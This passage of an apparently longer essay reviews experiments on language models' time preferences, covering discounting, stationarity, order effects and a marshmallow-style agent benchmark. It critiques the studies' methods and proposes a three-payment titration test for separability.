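Neither experiment can show that a model violates stationarity. Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now, $1,500 in one year and $2,000 in two years. If utility is proportional to dollars, these preferences fit a hyperbolic function with a k of 0.5 per year. But they also fit exponential discounting with a gamma of 0.9 if u(1,500) is u(1,000)/0.9 and u(2,000) is u(1,000)/0.81. Because the immediate payment never changes, some u will always make exponential discounting fit, as long as the matching payment rises with the delay. The same argument applies to the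 experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which the delayed payment never changes.

A test of stationarity has to delay both rewards. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) include a suitable pair of questions in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, the second of which offers $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. They report that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four and Claude 2 to one. But these totals include questions about both risk and time, so they don't show which models violated stationarity. A single pair of answers would also be weak evidence, because a model that answered at random would choose the $100 when the rewards were near and the $110 when they were distant a quarter of the time.

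### A questionnaire and a search for flip points

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Each of its 27 items offers a smaller payment today or a larger one after a delay.

| Respondent | Estimated k per day | Answers consistent with that k |
|---|---|---|
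| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| People in a comparison group | 0.013 | 96% |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 94% |

A reward of $100 in 60 days is worth about $91 today with a k of 0.0016 and about $56 with a k of 0.013. By this measure the models are far more patient than people, the opposite of what Ross and colleagues reported in 2024. The two studies used different models and different questions, so they don't show that newer models are more patient.

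Rios-Sialer and colleagues got a different result when they tested the Qwen models another way. For each questionnaire item, they kept the immediate payment and the delay fixed and varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's choice flipped. Qwen3-4B's choice flipped on 26 of the 27 items. The median k at these points was 0.018 and the mean was 0.076, about 7 and 30 times the questionnaire estimate. The model therefore seemed more patient than people on the questionnaire but less patient than people when tested this way.

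They also ran the search with the models writing out their reasoning before they answered, and with the models playing a person dependent on heroin:

| Model and role | Items with a flip point, no written reasoning | Items with a flip point, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no role | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin role | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, no role | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin role | 9 | 13 |

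Written reasoning made the smaller model reject almost any delay. With no assigned role, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, citing "immediate needs or opportunities". Written reasoning had the opposite effect on the larger model in the heroin role. It chose the later payment on 22 of the original 27 items and described waiting as part of recovery. It also chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, which violates the impatience axiom.

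A model can lack a flip point either because it always takes the money now or because it always waits, so the number of flip points doesn't by itself measure patience. The average k can also mislead. With written reasoning, Qwen3-4B's average k fell from 0.076 to 0.043, but this looks like greater patience only because the average leaves out the items on which the model refused every offer.

In the heroin role, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925. Any agent with a definite point of indifference will reverse its choice there, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues regard such sharp reversals as a sign that the model has no coherent preference. The written reasoning is better evidence of incoherence, since the model argued for taking the $47 in both cases and, on another item, wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait for $280. A model's stated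 reasons therefore don't reliably explain its choices.

These results are evidence against the formula x/(1 + kd) with a single k for each model, but not against amount-delay separability, because a curved utility function or a different discount function would make the estimated k vary between items even if separability held. Fitting one k assumes that value has the form D(t)u(x) and that u is proportional to dollars, so the fit can't test either assumption.

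### Models that need less compensation for longer delays

In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tested versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, with and without reasoning where possible. One set of questions offered a payment today or a larger one 7 to 180 days later. Another combined seven pairs of amounts, such as $10 and $12, with six pairs of dates, some of which delayed both payments. From the answers, Tak and colleagues estimated the probability that each model would wait, using the formula

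logit(P) = b0 + b1d + b2r

where P is that probability, d is the extra delay and r is the premium for waiting, as a share of the smaller payment. The function logit(P) is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P).

For an impatient agent that likes money, b1 should be negative and b2 positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium. Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for longer delays, even when it reasoned first. Most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, although turning its reasoning on or off changed the premium it required.

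A result like that for Qwen3-4B bears on impatience, which the theorems about amount-delay separability take for granted, and not on separability itself.

The formula may also exaggerate the problem. It treats a choice between $6 and $7 like one between $60 and $70, so it ignores the magnitude effect. It also treats a choice between today and two weeks like one between four weeks and six, so it assumes stationarity. If a model's choices depend on the size of the rewards or on how far away the sooner one is, the estimated slopes can be wrong.

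The individual choices allow more direct tests. A researcher could test impatience by offering $10 today or $12 after two, four or six weeks, and stationarity by comparing the choice between $10 today and $12 in two weeks with the choice between $10 in two weeks and $12 in four. Tak and colleagues included these combinations of amounts and dates but based their conclusions on the fitted probabilities.

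In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a shorter test, a list of eight choices in a single prompt. Each choice was between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. The model replied only with the number of the first choice at which it would wait.

This format can detect one violation of impatience, since a model that waits on the first choice turns down the same 20 cents available three weeks earlier. Otherwise it assumes much of what a test of consistency should check, because it has no way to record that a model would switch back and forth or would never wait. The list also can't test stationarity or amount-delay separability, because it uses only one later amount and one pair of dates.

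Mazyaki and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether instructions could change the models' answers. They told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the resulting discount factors, which could differ by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini came close to that maximum. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Telling the models that they were people in Iran, Europe or the United States had no reliable effect on any of them.

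Some models, including Grok 3 and Gemma, gave identical answers in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered ones. A model that always replies "2" would also give identical answers, so a researcher has to check that the answers change with the amounts before treating them as evidence of a stable preference.

### Deadlines and the order of the options

The largest of these experiments did vary the amounts, along with the order of the options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models 960 prompts each. Every prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also set a deadline between one month and 50 years away. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so choosing it was the coherent answer.

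The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, is a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without separate reasoning. It chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, about half the time:

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year option | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 made the same choice in both orders | Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option | Claude Opus 4.7 chose it | GPT-5.4 chose it |
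|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 6% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 0% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 6% | 92% | 0% | 3% |

The third column shows that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 nearly always took whichever option came first in the prompt, rather than weighing two close options. The original Qwen3-4B was less sensitive to order at the longer deadlines but more often wrong. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models, gave the coherent answer 95 to 100 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are the newest models in the experiments described here, so these results may not hold for newer models.

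Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models got these answers right by applying a ten-year cutoff rather than by reasoning about when the money would arrive. They note that the models almost never chose the larger sum when the deadline was under ten years and nearly always chose it when the deadline was exactly ten. But an agent that reasoned correctly would do the same, since the larger sum always arrived in ten years. A test in which the larger sum arrives in eight years and the deadline is nine would distinguish the two explanations.

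A deadline in effect sets the discount weight to zero for any reward that arrives after it. An agent that respects the deadline can still have a separable value, D(t)u(x), so the experiment tests whether a model applies the objective in its instructions, not whether its value is separable.

Without a deadline, the order of the options still affected the choices of some of the leading models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option 100 percent of the time when it came second and 23 percent when it came first, so its average of 62 percent mostly reflects position rather than a mild preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 varied much less, at 96 and 92 percent. GPT-5.4 also responded to the amount, choosing $100,000 in 62.5 percent of the cases that offered it and $300,000 every time it was offered.

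Researchers disagree about what order effects mean. Tak and colleagues offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow in both orders, and counted a choice that depended on the order as a violation of completeness. *Utility Engineering* instead interprets such choices as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows only "A" or "B", and indifference is consistent with completeness.

An example from *Utility Engineering* suggests a way to tell whether an order effect reflects indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever option that was. But it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. If an order effect disappears when one option gets much better, indifference is a good explanation. Indifference can't explain the order effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with deadlines of one to five years. If the model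 took the deadline into account, the larger sum was useless, so it should have chosen the $20,000. If it ignored the deadline, raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 should have broken any tie, but the order effect hardly changed.

The model's internal activity carried more information about time than its choices did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that deadlines from seconds to centuries formed an ordered pattern in the model's later layers. By the point where the model begins its reply, a division between two choices had replaced that pattern. Adding a suitable vector to the activity at one layer multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. This shows that researchers can push the model toward waiting, but it doesn't show that the model trades amount against delay at a consistent rate.

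### A test with three payments

All these experiments offer one reward per option, so they can't test separability across periods. A better test would offer streams of three payments, with one today, one in four weeks and one in eight weeks. Every option should state all three payments, including any zeros, because the hidden-zero effect described earlier shows that leaving out a zero can change people's choices.

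The first step is titration, adjusting an amount until two options are equally good. Let (20, 40) stand for $20 today and $40 in four weeks, with the third payment the same in both options. To find the payment today that would make up for getting only $20 in four weeks, the researcher offers the model a choice between (20, 40) and (*a*, 20) for nine values of *a*. The researcher asks each question once with the options in each order, using a fresh conversation every time. The model should switch to (*a*, 20) as *a* rises, and the switch marks its point of indifference. Testing all nine values is safer than the search for a flip point described above, because a search can return one flip point when the model has several.

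Four titrations of this kind test the hexagon condition, and repeating them with a different third payment tests joint independence. Suppose an imaginary model gives these answers:

| Titration | Third payment $0 | Third payment $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a so that (a, 20) is as good as (20, 40) | a = 38 | a = 32 |
| 2. Find b so that (b, 20) is as good as (a, 40) | b = 56 | b = 44 |
| 3. Find c so that (20, c) is as good as (a, 40) | c = 60 | c = 60 |
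| 4. Find d so that (d, 40) is as good as (a, c) | d = 56 | d = 44 |

The hexagon condition requires b and d to be equal, and they are equal in both columns. An additive value fits these choices between the first two payments when the third payment is fixed at either level. The model would pass if the researcher stopped at these tests.

But the answers differ between the columns. The model values a dollar in four weeks at 90 cents today when the third payment is zero, and at only 60 cents when it is $100. Its ranking of the first two payments therefore depends on a third that both options share, which no additive value can represent. For example, leaving out the third payment's own value, the model prefers (20, 40) to (35, 20) by 56 to 53 when the third payment is zero, but prefers (35, 20) by 47 to 44 when the third payment is $100.

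With a real model, the difference between $38 and $32 could be noise, so the researcher should repeat every titration under identical conditions. If the answers to the first titration have a standard deviation of $3, then with 20 repeats in each column the $6 difference is more than six times its standard error. If the standard deviation is $15, the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and the test is inconclusive. To compare b and d, the researcher has to repeat all four titrations as a set, because an error in a affects the later answers.

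Two further checks would help interpret the results. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the name of whoever makes the payments, shows how much the model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the rewards. Offering a choice in which one option pays more on every date shows whether the amounts affect the model's answer. If it still chooses by the position of the options, its answers don't reveal a preference that the other tests could analyze.

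The whole procedure is practical to run. Each titration has 18 questions (nine amounts, each in two orders), so eight titrations repeated 20 times take 2,880 questions. That is three times as many as Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked each model in their experiment with deadlines.

A similar procedure with single rewards tests amount-delay separability. Suppose titration shows that the model values $100 in eight weeks the same as $81 now, and $90 in eight weeks the same as $81 in four. The Thomsen condition then requires it to value $100 in four weeks the same as $90 now. The researcher should also find the payment in four weeks that the model values the same as $100 in eight, and then the payment now that it values the same as that four-week payment. If the result isn't $81, the model's discounting doesn't compound.

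A drawback of using dollar payments is that a model may treat the question as an exercise in finance. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked models to explain their answers, only Grok mentioned an interest or discount rate. A model that calculated the present value of every option would pass all of these tests, but only because it had applied the additive formula. It could behave quite differently in a task that didn't look like a finance problem.

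### Stated choices and conduct in long tasks

In the experiments described so far, a model states one choice and the conversation ends, but an agent on a long task faces the same choice many times. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow experiment that psychologists use with children. Every simulated minute, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could either wait or eat the marshmallow, which earned one point and ended its run. If it waited about 20 minutes, it received two points.

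In 19,200 runs, 75.9 percent of agents waited to the end, 12.5 percent ate at the first opportunity, and 11.6 percent waited for a while and then ate. Discounting alone, even hyperbolic discounting, can't explain this last group if the discount function depends only on delay. The two-point reward for waiting gets closer every minute while the value of eating at once stays the same, so an agent willing to wait 19 minutes should be even more willing to wait five.

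A small chance of giving in each minute would explain the observed losses. After the first minute, an average risk of about 0.75 percent per minute is enough. Such a risk matters more in a longer task. If an agent chooses to wait in 99 percent of single questions and its lapses are independent, it has only a 37 percent chance of choosing to wait in all of 100 questions.

Agents playing a child had 66 times the odds of eating in a given minute compared with agents playing an adult. Agents that could see what others had chosen ate more readily than isolated ones. Requiring agents to question themselves before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42 percent. When Manakina and colleagues removed both the age and the instructions about liking sweets, nearly all agents waited to the end. Most of the early eating therefore seems to reflect how the model plays a character rather than how it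 weighs one point now against two later.

When asked to choose between $20 and $30, the Qwen3 model in *Sparks of Rationality* first wrote that an AI can't receive money, considered answering "Indifferent", and tried to guess what the user was testing. It then chose the $30. A stated choice reached this way is weak evidence of what the model would do when its choices have consequences within a task.

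*Utility Engineering* compares models' forced choices with their answers to open questions. The researchers inferred a ranking of outcomes from each model's forced choices, then asked open questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire. The largest models named their top-ranked option a little over 60 percent of the time. The rankings therefore predict these models' written answers, but imperfectly, and the comparison did not test what models do over many steps.

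A more informative experiment would apply the three-payment test to an agent's conduct. For example, an agent could do a simulated job in three stages, with the first two scored on the quality of its work. In the first stage, it could either submit a quick draft for a few points or do groundwork that raises its score in the second. The third stage would award a fixed number of points whatever the agent had done, zero in some runs and many in others. If the agent maximizes a sum of points, the size of that fixed award shouldn't affect whether it submits the draft. Repeated runs with the same award would provide a baseline for noise. The researcher could also put the same choice to the model as a single question and compare its answer with what the agent did.
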